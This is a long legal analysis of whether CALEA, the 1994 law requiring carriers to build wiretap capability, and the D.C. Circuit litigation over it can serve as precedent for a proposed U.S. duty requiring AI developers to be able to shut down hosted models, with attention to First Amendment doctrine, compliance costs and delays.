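# CALEA and other build duties on communications carriers as precedent for AI shutdown duties

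## Background: duties to build, orders to act, and the First Amendment

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) is a 1994 U.S. federal law that requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that court-ordered wiretaps work. Since 2005 it has also covered broadband providers and companies that carry phone calls over the internet. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a similar duty for artificial intelligence. Their House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to shut those systems down.

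CALEA, the law that made phone companies build wiretap access, is an appealing precedent for a law that would make AI developers build an off switch. For three decades Congress has dictated part of the design of private communications networks for the sake of public safety, and no court has struck the law down. But the lawsuits over CALEA were about the wording of the statute and produced no ruling on freedom of speech, which is one of the main objections an AI developer could raise.

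### What a developer can switch off

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that the developer's computers adjusted during training. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference. With a hosted model, the developer loads the weights onto specialised processors in a data centre that it owns or rents. Users send requests to the data centre over the internet and receive the replies that the processors compute, but they never hold the weights. The developer can therefore cancel one customer's access, refuse all incoming requests, halt the inference programs, or cut power to the machines. A telephone company has much the same control over a call that passes through its own switch.

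Once a developer posts a model's weights for download, anyone with adequate hardware can run the model without any connection to the developer. The developer can take down the download page and turn off its own servers, but the downloaded copies will keep working, and it cannot send them a stop command. The same is true of stolen weights. Lieu and Moran's bill covers companies that offer a model to others through a hosted service or a programmatic interface (a connection through which other software sends requests). It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions. A duty to be able to shut down every copy would be impossible to meet for a model already released, and it would work as a ban on release for a model not yet released. Such a ban would raise a separate speech question, because posting a file for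 the public looks much more like publishing than running a server does.

### Building, securing and using a capability

People arguing over kill switches often conflate three things that the law can treat separately. The first is a capability mandate, a legal duty to design or equip a system so that it can do a stated thing, whether or not anyone later orders it done. CALEA is one example, and another is a shutdown duty, which requires an AI developer to be able to stop, suspend or restrict a model it runs. The second is a duty to keep the capability secure and tested, which concerns who can access the controls and whether the controls work. The third is a shutdown order, a government command to use the capability in a particular case.

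Theatre fire safety is a rough parallel. The building code requires fire exits, inspectors check that the doors aren't chained, and a fire marshal may order the theatre emptied during a play. Of these, only the marshal's order interrupts a performance. An owner who had lost a lawsuit over the cost of the exits could still sue if the marshal emptied the theatre because he disliked the play.

Lieu and Moran put the duty to build a shutdown capability in one subsection of their bill and the emergency power to give orders in another. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, also presents them as two separate powers. The bill covers security and testing in less detail. It requires developers to "maintain" the capability, but its audit clause applies only after an order, when the government checks that the developer has obeyed.

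The separation matters because each element burdens a company and its users differently. A duty to build a capability costs the company money and constrains its engineering, but doesn't silence anyone when it takes effect. If the capability is badly secured, it exposes users to attackers. A shutdown order can cut off every user at once. A court that upholds the duty to build a capability has not approved any particular use of it.

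### When speech protection applies, and how strictly

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Most business regulation does not implicate it, so a challenger must first show that the law affects expression. The U.S. Supreme Court described several ways a law can do so in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a case about a law that would close a video platform unless its Chinese parent sold it. A law may regulate expression directly, regulate conduct that has an expressive element, or regulate activity with no expressive element but disproportionately burden people engaged in speech. The Court conceded that it had no clear framework for deciding when such a disproportionate burden triggers First Amendment review, and it assumed without deciding that the TikTok law did. A shutdown duty might well raise the same unsettled question. Developers could also argue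 that their software is itself speech. Lower courts have concluded that computer code can be protected when it communicates ideas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026).

If the First Amendment does apply, the level of scrutiny depends largely on whether the law is content-based. A law is content-based on its face if it singles out a topic or message, as would a law telling developers to stop any model that criticises the army. A law covering every hosted model above a certain training cost would be neutral on its face, but it would still count as content-based if the government could not justify it without referring to the content of the speech, or adopted it out of disagreement with the message.

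Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Governments rarely succeed. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that strict scrutiny works only if almost every law reviewed under it fails. Content-neutral laws, which burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content, normally face intermediate scrutiny. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive option. Rational-basis review is more lenient than either test and upholds a law for almost any conceivable legitimate reason.

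Intermediate scrutiny for laws aimed at conduct goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). In March 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft registration certificate on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse, in front of a crowd that included FBI agents, to persuade others to oppose the war. Congress had made it a crime the year before to knowingly destroy such a certificate. The Court was unwilling to treat all conduct as speech whenever someone means to express an idea by it. Even assuming that the burning was partly speech, it upheld the conviction under a test with four requirements:

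1. The regulation must lie within the government's constitutional power. Congress has broad power to raise armies.
2. It must further an important or substantial interest. The certificates proved that a man had registered, helped him and his draft board to communicate, and reminded him to report changes of address or status.
3. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing free expression. The law covered destruction in private as well as in public, and the Court found that O'Brien's conviction rested on the harm to the draft system, not on his message.
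4. The incidental restriction on speech must be no greater than is essential to the interest. The Court considered the law narrow and precisely drawn.

The appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that because regulations already required men to keep their certificates with them, the new law only added a punishment for protesters. The Supreme Court replied that Congress may protect the same system by overlapping means, and it refused to strike down an otherwise valid statute over its sponsors' possible motives. That refusal is in slight tension with the later rule that a law adopted out of disagreement with a message counts as content-based. Later cases also relaxed the word "essential" in the fourth requirement, so that a law now must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

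O'Brien complained of an incidental burden, which is a limit on speech that results from regulating something other than speech. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to such a burden. Texas required websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of a site's material is sexual content harmful to minors. The justices held, six to three, that the state was regulating minors' access, which it may do, and that the burden on adults was incidental. The level of review is not fully settled. Two months later, the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that the Court had sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny to incidental burdens and sometimes something close to rational-basis review.

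*Paxton* also contains an argument that supporters of a shutdown duty could borrow. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a state's power to keep minors away from certain material includes the ordinary and appropriate means of exercising it, such as requiring proof of age. By the same logic, a government that may lawfully order a dangerous model stopped could require its developer to install the means of stopping it. But this argument depends on first establishing that the order would be lawful, and a law that only requires the capability does not establish that.

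The government cannot secure the easier test by calling speech "conduct". Colorado tried this when it applied its ban on conversion therapy for minors to a counsellor who only talks with her clients. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the label and looked at what the law did in her case. According to the Court's syllabus, a law's burden on speech is incidental if the law restricts speech only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content. Much of the argument over AI would probably be about the second possibility. A chatbot produces text, so its developer can describe any shutdown as stopping speech. The government's best reply is that it would shut the model down because of what the system does, such as evading its operators' control, regardless of what its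 text said.

Compelled speech is speech that the government forces someone to utter, and courts usually treat a law that compels a particular message as content-based. *Chiles* discusses an earlier decision about a California law that required crisis pregnancy clinics to make certain statements to their clients. The justices treated that law as a regulation of content, but left room for laws that require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts in commercial speech. A developer could use this doctrine to challenge a capability mandate by arguing that the government is forcing the developer's engineers to write code.

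A prior restraint is an official order that stops speech before it occurs, and courts apply a heavy presumption against it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's national security claims. The prior restraint objection fits a shutdown order much better than a shutdown duty, because the duty by itself halts no output.

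The difference between a duty to build and an order to act also affects what a challenger has to prove. A developer that sues before receiving an order will usually have to challenge the law on its face. The Congressional Research Service explains that in a speech case, this means showing that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to settle such challenges to Florida and Texas social media laws because it knew too little about which services the laws covered and how. A developer that has received an order can challenge that order alone, on its own facts.

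### What makes a case a precedent

A court's holding, meaning the legal point it had to decide to reach its result, binds the courts below it. A federal appeals court's holding also binds later panels of the same court, while courts elsewhere may find it persuasive or ignore it. The two main CALEA lawsuits ended in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, where the AI Kill Switch Act would send challenges to shutdown orders. Any holding about freedom of speech in those decisions would therefore bind the panels hearing those challenges. But a holding about what CALEA's words mean does not settle what a different statute means, let alone whether that statute is constitutional.

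A decision also does not settle a constitutional point that it leaves unmentioned. The standard authority is *Webster v. Fall* (1925), a dispute over payments to a member of the Osage Tribe, who had sued the Secretary of the Interior and two subordinate officials. Nobody had served the Secretary with the papers, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the suit could not proceed without him. The plaintiff's lawyer pointed to earlier cases in which the Court had ruled on claims against subordinates alone. Justice Sutherland answered that nobody had raised the problem in those cases, and that questions that "merely lurk in the record", neither brought to the court's attention nor ruled upon, do not become precedents.

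The *Webster* rule has a limit. In a later tax case, the government tried to discount an earlier decision because the opinion had not discussed certain terms in the insurance policies at issue. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the rule but did not apply it, because it had the full documents before it in the earlier case. An opinion's silence is therefore not quite enough to discount the CALEA cases as precedent on freedom of speech. A challenger also has to check what the parties put before the judges.

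Supporters of a shutdown duty can argue that long practice favours them, since CALEA has been in force since 1994. Long practice sometimes helps courts interpret the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service's *The Modes of Constitutional Analysis* gives the example of *Marsh v. Chambers* (1983), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state legislature to open its sessions with a chaplain's prayer, partly because Congress had done the same since the founding. The law review article *Doing Gloss* gives reliance as one reason for such deference, because officials and the public arrange their affairs around a settled practice. *Paxton* also counted tradition in the government's favour, treating strict scrutiny as a poor fit for laws long accepted as legitimate.

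CALEA is weak support for an argument from historical practice, partly because it is recent. In *Chiles*, Colorado tried to place its law within a long tradition of licensing, but the justices were unpersuaded, noting that the first state bill to license counsellors dated only from 1976. CALEA came eighteen years after that. The more serious problem is that carriers are private companies that built wiretap access because a statute required it. Blocher and Lemos (2026) point out that most scholarship on historical practice concerns contests between Congress and the president, where repeated conduct carries weight because officials could have acted otherwise and the rival branch did not object. The carriers' compliance is good evidence that such a mandate is workable, but much weaker evidence that it is constitutional.

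## The 1994 wiretap-capability law and what carriers had to build

When Congress took up the bill that became CALEA, American telephone companies had been legally required to help with wiretaps for twenty-four years, but they weren't required to run networks that police could tap. CALEA added that requirement. It also limited what officials could demand, how a tap could be started and how much of the cost carriers would pay.

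### From helping with a wiretap to building for one

Congress authorised court-ordered wiretaps in 1968, in a law usually called Title III, but did not say what telephone companies had to do to help. Soon afterwards the FBI asked a local company for leased lines and connections for a tap, and the company refused. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that no statute allowed a court to compel the company to help. Congress passed such a statute two months later, as the House Judiciary Committee recounted in its report on the CALEA bill, *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994). Since then, a judge who approves a tap must, if investigators ask, order the company to provide whatever information, facilities and technical help the tap needs. The government pays the company's reasonable expenses.

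The U.S. Supreme Court read that duty broadly in 1977, but no court had decided whether a company also had to design its network so that its help would be useful.

For a long time the question hardly mattered, because a home telephone had its own wires running to the exchange and a tap was, in the FBI's description, a simple matter of attaching wires to terminal posts. If something went wrong, police negotiated with the one company that served the area. Newer services made tapping harder. When a suspect forwards his calls, the switch (the specialised computer that connects calls) can redirect them before they reach the wires to his house, so a tap on those wires misses them. A mobile phone has no such wires. On a digital line, many conversations travel together as data, and someone has to pick out the right one. The break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly also left police with many more companies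 to negotiate with.

The committee drew on three sources of evidence. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, interviewed phone companies, equipment makers and the FBI. It found that police had trouble tapping call forwarding, fibre-optic lines and an early digital telephone service called ISDN, but also that the FBI had not adequately defined what it needed. In March 1994 FBI Director Louis Freeh told a hearing that an informal survey of police agencies had found 91 incidents in which technology kept them from fully carrying out authorised surveillance. Because some people still doubted that there was a problem, the FBI went back to the agencies and raised the count to 183.

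In 54 of the 183 incidents, mobile networks had too few ports, which limited how many taps could run at once. In another 33, police could not capture the digits a suspect dialled and the sound of the call at the same time. Speed dialling, voice dialling and call waiting accounted for 20 incidents, voice mail for 12 and call forwarding for 10.

These figures show that the problem existed but not how common it was. The FBI supplied the details on condition that they stay confidential, and the committee gave no total of attempted taps for comparison. A company can also fix a shortage of ports by buying more equipment. The third source, the industry itself, is more persuasive, because the phone companies had good reason to deny a problem they might have to pay to solve. Senator Patrick Leahy asked Roy Neel, president of the United States Telephone Association, whether police would soon lose much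 of their ability to wiretap. Neel answered that this was "probably true" in a number of cases involving new services.

The committee named three policies that the bill had to balance:

1. to preserve a narrowly focused capability for police to carry out properly authorised taps;
2. to protect privacy as technology became more powerful and more revealing;
3. to avoid impeding new communications services and technologies.

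Earlier proposals had given much less weight to the last two. They covered every provider of electronic communications, which the committee said meant every business and institution in the country, and they would have barred any service that police could not tap. The law review article *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* (1997) describes this as de facto licensing authority over new communications technology. Phone companies and civil liberties groups opposed that approach, and Congress dropped it.

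### The four capabilities

The final text, the U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), became law on 25 October 1994. Section 1002(a) of title 47 of the U.S. Code, where the requirements now sit, obliges a telecommunications carrier to make sure that its equipment can do four things:

1. Isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen, without including anyone else's.
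2. Isolate the call-identifying information that is reasonably available to the carrier. This is the dialling and signalling data that show where a call comes from and where it goes.
3. Deliver both to the government in a form that it can send over its own lines to a place away from the carrier's premises.
4. Do all this unobtrusively and with a minimum of interference with the customer's service, while protecting the privacy of other communications and the secrecy of the tap.

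In the final text, lawmakers tightened the committee's version of this list by adding the words "pursuant to a court order or other lawful authorization" to each of the first three items.

The committee wanted the list of requirements to be "both a floor and a ceiling". Freeh had testified that police sought no more access than they had had before, and the committee urged everyone involved to read the requirements narrowly. A long dispute still followed over extra features the FBI wanted.

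Two supporting duties help carriers provide the capabilities on the list. The Attorney General must publish an estimate of how many taps and number traces police will need to run at once, so that carriers know how much capacity to install. Equipment makers must supply the necessary features to carriers at a reasonable charge, because phone companies buy their switches and cannot easily rewrite the software.

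### What officials may not demand

Section 1002(b)(1) bars law enforcement officials from using CALEA to require any specific design of equipment or to prohibit a carrier from adopting any equipment, service or feature. CALEA therefore specifies what a carrier's network must be able to do and leaves the engineering to the carrier. A shutdown duty written the same way would set a result, such as how quickly a model must stop, and let the developer choose the mechanism.

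CALEA also exempts private networks, such as those that connect cash machines to banks, and facilities that only link one carrier to another. It exempts information services too, which the committee took to include email, online services such as America Online, and internet service providers. Police can still get a court order to tap these systems, and the owners must cooperate, but they do not have to design the systems to be tapped. The committee reasoned that a broader mandate was neither practical nor justified, because police had always served most of their orders on the public telephone network.

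CALEA exempts information services, which it defines as offering a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or retrieving information via telecommunications. A hosted AI model fits that description closely. In 1994 Congress imposed the build duty on companies that carry other people's messages and exempted those that produce or store information. The FCC later used a clause about replacements for local telephone service to extend the duty to broadband and some internet calls, but the exemption for information services is still in the statute.

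Under section 1002(b)(3), a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications, or ensure that the government can, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. The committee added that a carrier may offer encryption for which it keeps no key. If it does, the police may be unable to understand the intercepted signal that the carrier hands over.

Under section 1004, any interception inside a carrier's switching premises requires a court order or other lawful authority, and an individual officer or employee of the carrier must deliberately activate it. The committee explained that police would therefore be unable to switch on taps remotely. In 1999 the FCC issued detailed rules on how carriers must supervise the employees involved and keep records of each interception. Requiring the carrier to activate taps puts a second organisation between the government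 and the capability, but it offers less protection against outsiders who break into the system.

### Standards, enforcement and money

Section 1006 leaves it first to industry to turn the four general requirements into engineering specifications. A carrier that follows a publicly available standard from an industry body counts as compliant, which lawyers call a safe harbour. A carrier may instead meet the requirements another way. If no standard exists, a carrier may still launch a service, but it must meet the requirements.

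Any person or agency, including privacy groups, the FBI and the carriers, can petition the FCC to write a standard if none exists or if the petitioner considers the existing one deficient. The FCC's standard must meet the law's requirements by cost-effective methods, protect the privacy of communications that police have no authority to intercept, keep costs down for residential customers, encourage new technology, and allow reasonable time for the change.

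The courts enforce CALEA. If a carrier cannot carry out a tap that a judge has approved, the judge may order the carrier to comply. The Attorney General may also sue without waiting for a failed tap. Under section 1007, the judge must first find that police have no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier's facilities. The judge must also find that compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology, or would have been if the carrier had acted in time. A carrier that violates the order faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

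Section 1008 again uses the phrase "reasonably achievable", letting a carrier ask the FCC whether compliance meets that test for equipment installed after 1 January 1995. The FCC must consider whether compliance would impose significant difficulty or expense on the carrier or its users. It weighs ten listed factors, including public safety, privacy, telephone rates, competition and the carrier's finances, and any others it thinks appropriate. If the FCC finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable, the Attorney General may pay the extra cost. If the Attorney General declines, the carrier counts as compliant.

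So a carrier could lawfully launch a service that police could not tap. The committee accepted this openly, calling it the "exact opposite" of the earlier proposals. The same exception in an AI law would allow a developer to run a model that it could not reasonably equip with an off switch, which is the situation a shutdown duty is meant to prevent.

Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995. Carriers generally had to cover the cost of making newer equipment comply. If a carrier asked for payment for the older equipment and the government did not agree to pay, that equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it.

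### A tap on a mobile phone, step by step

Suppose federal agents suspect a man of running a drug ring from his mobile phone. Drug cases made up 71 per cent of American wiretaps in 1996, according to *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age*.

The agents and a prosecutor decide whether to apply for a tap. They must show a judge that other investigative methods would not work and that there is probable cause to believe the suspect is committing a crime on the statute's list. The judge decides whether to approve the tap and, if the prosecutor asks, directs the mobile company to assist. Judges rarely refuse. In 1996 they approved 1,149 wiretap applications and denied one.

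The agents serve the order on the company but do not touch its network. A company employee accepts the order and activates the tap. The company's equipment then copies the calls to and from the suspect's phone as they happen, along with the numbers on each call, and leaves out other customers' traffic. The company delivers the copy over a line the agency has arranged, and the agents listen from their own premises. They are supposed to limit their interception of innocent conversations, a duty known as minimisation.

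If a suspect travels outside a carrier's service area and the carrier loses access to his calls, it does not have to continue the wiretap. But it must make sure the government can find out which provider has picked up the service, so that agents can approach that provider. If the suspect encrypts his own messages, the carrier only has to pass on the encrypted data.

When the investigation ends, the suspect receives notice of the tap. If prosecutors want to use the recordings at trial, he can challenge the grounds for the order and how agents carried it out.

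CALEA only requires the carrier to install the equipment and have an employee activate the tap. Title III, which was already in force, requires a judge's approval, probable cause, minimisation and notice. An AI shutdown duty would have no comparable body of established law to rely on, so legislators would also have to write the rules for shutdown orders.

Those rules can also loosen after the equipment is in place. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* argues that Congress passed CALEA on the premise that wiretap law was strict and strictly enforced by the courts, and that this premise was already failing. Congress had expanded the list of crimes that justify a tap from 26 in 1968 to 95 in 1996. One appeals court had approved the FBI's practice of listening to two out of every three minutes of every call, although less than 3 per cent of what agents intercepted proved relevant. A later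 Congress could likewise widen the grounds for using a shutdown capability without amending the duty to build it.

### What compliance cost and how long it took

Carriers were supposed to have the four capabilities by 25 October 1998. The FBI expected to agree on a technical standard within a year, and consultants thought the industry would need three more years to build to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. The industry did not publish its standard until December 1997, over the objections of law enforcement, which wanted more features. The FCC moved the general deadline to June 2000 because the equipment would not be ready, and gave carriers until June 2002 to add the disputed features. Many carriers then obtained individual extensions to 2004, and some applied for further extensions to 2006.

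Congress contributed to the delay. It appropriated nothing in 1995. In 1996 it set up a fund but blocked spending until the FBI produced a detailed plan, and in 1997 it added no money. Deposits into the fund eventually totaled $499.6 million, most of them made in 2000 and 2001.

The FBI chose to spend most of the money on nationwide software licences from switch manufacturers, so that carriers could install the intercept programs free of charge. By the end of 2007 the licences had cost almost $452 million, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's audit, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008). Only about $7.5 million had gone to carriers for installing, activating and testing the software. Congress took back just over $40 million in 2007, which left $5,037 in the fund. The auditors could not say whether the prices were reasonable, because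 the manufacturers had refused to give the FBI adequate cost information.

Intercept software was often left inactive after it had been bought. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) reports an FBI estimate that only 10 to 20 per cent of landline switches had active intercept software more than ten years after the law passed. The estimate was about 50 per cent for mobile switches from before 1995 and 90 per cent for newer ones. These figures are rough because the FBI had assumed that any carrier not asking for an extension was compliant, and the FCC admitted that nobody had a complete list of carriers. A separate FBI survey, which 258 carriers answered, produced a better but still poor result. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's 2008 audit, nearly 40 per cent of switches could not produce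 a compliant tap.

The reimbursement rule explains much of the gap between old and new equipment. Five landline carriers told the auditors they had activated the software on all their newer switches, but on only 39 per cent of those they identified as older. One had activated it on none of its 1,900 older switches. Several were waiting for the FBI to pay, and the law treated their older switches as compliant until it did.

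Nobody seems to have established the full cost to private companies. The Congressional Research Service reports an industry estimate of about $1.3 billion for full compliance and an FBI estimate of $500 million to $1 billion. Congress authorised $500 million, the lowest of these figures. The auditors doubted that anyone could calculate the total precisely, but individual companies gave them some idea of the burden. One internet-calling provider had contracted to pay an outside firm about $100,000 to develop its intercept system, plus at least $14,000 a month and $2,000 for each tap.

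The software worked well where carriers activated it. Before CALEA, carrier staff and police both had to be present at the switch, and the intercepted material could take several weeks to arrive. Afterwards, carrier staff could set up a tap from a central office, and a New York official told the auditors that his agency could start one on a mobile phone within a day. Carriers still introduced new services before they could intercept them, as some mobile carriers did with push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie feature.

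As of March 2006, the government had never asked a court to enforce CALEA. The FBI said it had no one to sue, because older equipment counted as compliant if the government had not paid to upgrade it, and extensions covered the rest. An industry representative concluded instead that the Justice Department had never found a case in which it could prove a violation that cost it important evidence. Local police said they needed taps immediately, and one official said a hearing would take three months.

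Judging by this law, a four-year deadline can slip badly when the government and industry disagree about what the required capability includes. CALEA's delay did limited damage, partly because criminals were moving to mobile phones, where compliance was better. A government worried about a dangerous AI model could not count on similar circumstances to limit the damage from a delay.

### Objections during passage

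The House Judiciary Committee's report records objections about privacy, cost and innovation, and the final law addresses each of them in some form. The report contains no objection that the bill would abridge freedom of speech. On a different constitutional question, the committee defended letting private industry bodies write the standards, citing a 1908 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a railway association to set the height of couplings on freight cars.

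A committee report is a summary, so someone may have raised the speech objection in testimony, in a letter or on the floor. But it was unlikely to be prominent, because carriers transmitted their customers' words without claiming them as their own, and a working tap lets every call go through. The more natural constitutional objection was about unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment, and privacy groups raised it later when they attacked parts of the industry's technical standard.

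## The first lawsuit: which surveillance features the FCC could require

CALEA requires carriers to supply "call-identifying information", which it defines as dialling or signalling information that identifies a communication's origin, direction, destination or termination. Those terms are easy to apply to a call between two telephones, but harder when a caller puts someone on hold, forwards his calls or presses keys to reach his bank balance. In August 2000 Judge Tatel (2000), writing for a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, considered whether the FCC had interpreted those terms too broadly.

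### An industry standard attacked from both sides

The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) and a second standards body published the industry's technical standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997. A carrier that followed this "J-Standard" would fall within CALEA's safe harbour. The standard defined all four terms as telephone numbers. For example, the origin was the caller's number, and the termination was the number of the person who finally received the call.

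The J-Standard also required carriers to supply the location of the antenna a mobile phone was using, and to deliver data sent in packets. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to remove both requirements. The Justice Department and the FBI asked it to add nine features, known as the punch list. TIA filed its own petition in April 1998. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, TIA wanted the FCC to decide whether the standard required too much or too little, and to suspend enforcement of CALEA in the meantime.

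In its *Third Report and Order* (1999), the FCC kept both disputed J-Standard features and added six of the nine on the punch list, two of them only in part. It rejected the other three, which would have told police whether a tap was working, whether the line delivering its output had failed, and whether the suspect had changed the services he subscribed to.

Nobody challenged two of the six additions in court. One lets police keep listening to a conference call after the suspect puts it on hold, though not after he hangs up. The other makes carriers time-stamp call data and deliver it promptly. The FBI wanted delivery within three seconds 99 per cent of the time, and TIA offered eight seconds 95 per cent of the time. The FCC adopted TIA's figures but measured the delay from the point the FBI wanted. A law requiring developers to be able to stop an AI model "promptly" would lead to the same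 kind of dispute over how many seconds to allow.

### The six features in court

The lawsuit concerned the other four additions and the two features already in the J-Standard. The estimates below come from the FCC, including its later *Order on Remand* (2002). They are the revenues that five equipment makers expected from selling each feature to carriers.

| Feature | What police would receive | Estimate | Court's decision |
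|---|---|---|---|
| Dialled-digit extraction | Every digit the suspect dials after a call connects | $121 million | Struck down |
| Party hold, join and drop | Who is on a conference call, and when each person joins, leaves or goes on hold | $64 million | Struck down |
| Subject-initiated signalling | The suspect's use of services such as call waiting and call forwarding | $35 million | Struck down |
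| In-band and out-of-band signalling | Signals from the network to the suspect's phone, such as busy tones and message lights | $57 million | Struck down |
| Antenna location | The antenna tower a mobile phone uses at the start and end of a call | In the J-Standard | Upheld |
| Packet data | Data packets, with both their addresses and their contents | In the J-Standard | Upheld |

Dialled-digit extraction was the most expensive and most intrusive of the four additions. Suppose a suspect calls a long-distance company's access number and, once connected, dials his friend's number. His local carrier has already connected the call, so it treats the later digits as part of the conversation. Police want those digits because they show whom he is really calling. But if he calls his bank instead, the later digits are his account number, and no available equipment could separate phone numbers from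 account numbers.

The difference matters because police can get telephone numbers much more easily than conversations. To record the numbers a suspect dials, they need only a pen register order rather than a wiretap order. A court issues a pen register order once an officer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. If carriers hand over every digit under that order, police may receive bank details and messages without meeting the wiretap standard.

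### Three claims, all under the statute

Two industry associations sued together with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Three other civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), filed a separate petition. TIA and several companies joined in to attack dialled-digit extraction in particular. As Tatel summarised their case, the challengers made three claims:

1. The FCC had exceeded its authority, because at least some of the information was neither the content of a call nor call-identifying information reasonably available to the carrier.
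2. It had failed to protect the privacy of communications that police had no authority to intercept.
3. It had failed to meet CALEA's requirements by cost-effective methods and to minimise the cost to residential customers.

Each claim relied on a provision of CALEA and none on the First Amendment, which the opinion never mentions. The Fourth Amendment came up only as an aid to interpreting the statute. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court had held that callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. The challengers argued that CALEA must distinguish call content from telephone numbers in the same way, so that police could get content with a wiretap order, numbers without one, and nothing else. Tatel found no sign that Congress had meant to adopt that distinction. He added that callers also voluntarily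 give the phone company much of the other information in dispute.

The ACLU and its allies had earlier told the FCC that listening to a conference call without the suspect on the line would breach statutory and constitutional limits on wiretapping. Their argument concerned surveillance, not speech, and they did not challenge the conference-call feature in court. The decision is therefore not a precedent on freedom of speech under the rule in *Webster v. Fall*. The court listed the claims specifically, so it is also unlikely that the briefs contained a speech argument the court failed to mention.

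### Why the four additions fell

Courts at the time reviewed an agency's reading of its own statute in two steps, under a 1984 decision called *Chevron*. If Congress had clearly settled the question, the court enforced its answer. If not, the court deferred to any reasonable reading by the agency. (The Supreme Court abandoned this deference in 2024.)

The industry argued that Congress had clearly limited call-identifying information to telephone numbers. The House committee's report gave this some support, but Tatel was unconvinced. He noted that Congress had used the phrase "telephone number" elsewhere in CALEA and could have used it in this definition, where it wrote "signaling" as well as "dialing". Congress had also barred police from getting a subscriber's location on a pen register order alone, a limit that would be pointless if call-identifying information covered only numbers. But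 nothing in the statute clearly required the punch-list features.

The industry also argued more broadly that Congress would not have forced carriers to build a capability that the surveillance laws gave police no power to use. Tatel called the argument interesting but insufficient to settle the meaning of CALEA, because Congress had not tied CALEA's definition to the one in the pen register law. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a duty to build shutdown capabilities beyond what any lawful shutdown order could require.

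The court never decided whether to defer to the FCC's reading of CALEA on the four additions, because the FCC hadn't explained that reading. The agency had used "origin" to mean an incoming caller's number, a tone announcing a second call, and the moment when someone on hold rejoins a conversation. It had used "termination" for busy signals, ringing tones and people dropping off a conference call. It never explained why the words could mean all these things. Tatel considered this especially serious because CALEA lets industry set the standard first, and the FCC had identified no deficiency in the J-Standard's definitions.

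The FCC also handled cost poorly. It had compared each feature's price with the price of the whole J-Standard and found the feature's price "not so exorbitant as to require automatic exclusion". It had not compared the features with other ways of getting the same information, or estimated how much they would add to household phone bills. Tatel noted that the punch list raised the cost of the J-Standard by more than 45 per cent and asked whether 90 per cent would have been too much. The FCC's lawyer had replied at the hearing, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise."

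The 45 per cent figure was too high for the features before the court, because it came from an estimate of $414 million for all nine items on the punch list, including the three the FCC had rejected. The four contested additions came to $277 million, or about 30 per cent of the J-Standard's $916 million. The criticism still holds at either figure, since the FCC had not said how it would recognise an excessive cost.

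Dialled-digit extraction, unlike the other features, also raised a privacy objection. The digits could include voicemail passwords, prescription numbers and messages to pagers, and no court had yet decided whether a pen register order was enough to obtain them. Commenters had suggested ways to give police the telephone numbers without the rest, but the FCC had rejected these as too expensive and slow for police. Tatel found this answer entirely unsatisfactory, because any privacy protection burdens the police to some extent. The FCC's lawyer said the agency had approached the privacy questions with "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying".

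The court cancelled the parts of the order that required the four features and sent those parts back to the FCC. It did not hold that CALEA forbids the features. This part of the ruling rested on the FCC's failure to explain its decision, so the end of *Chevron* deference does not undermine it.

### Why antenna location and packet data survived

The FCC had given reasons for keeping antenna location. A mobile phone signals to a nearby tower at the start and end of a call, which fits the statutory phrase "signaling information". The tower's location also gives police roughly what they used to learn from a landline number, which usually corresponds to an address. Cost was not a problem, because the industry had put the feature in its own standard. On privacy, the Justice Department accepted that police needed more than a pen register order to obtain locations. The FCC had also refused a New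 York police request for the capability to pinpoint a phone throughout a call by comparing signals from several towers.

Packet data was a closer case. A packet contains an address and part of a message. Carriers said they could not separate the two, so police with only a pen register order would inevitably receive some of the message. The FBI said police equipment could separate them. The FCC decided it did not know enough to impose a technical solution. It asked TIA to study the problem for a year and, in the meantime, required carriers to deliver whole packets by September 2001.

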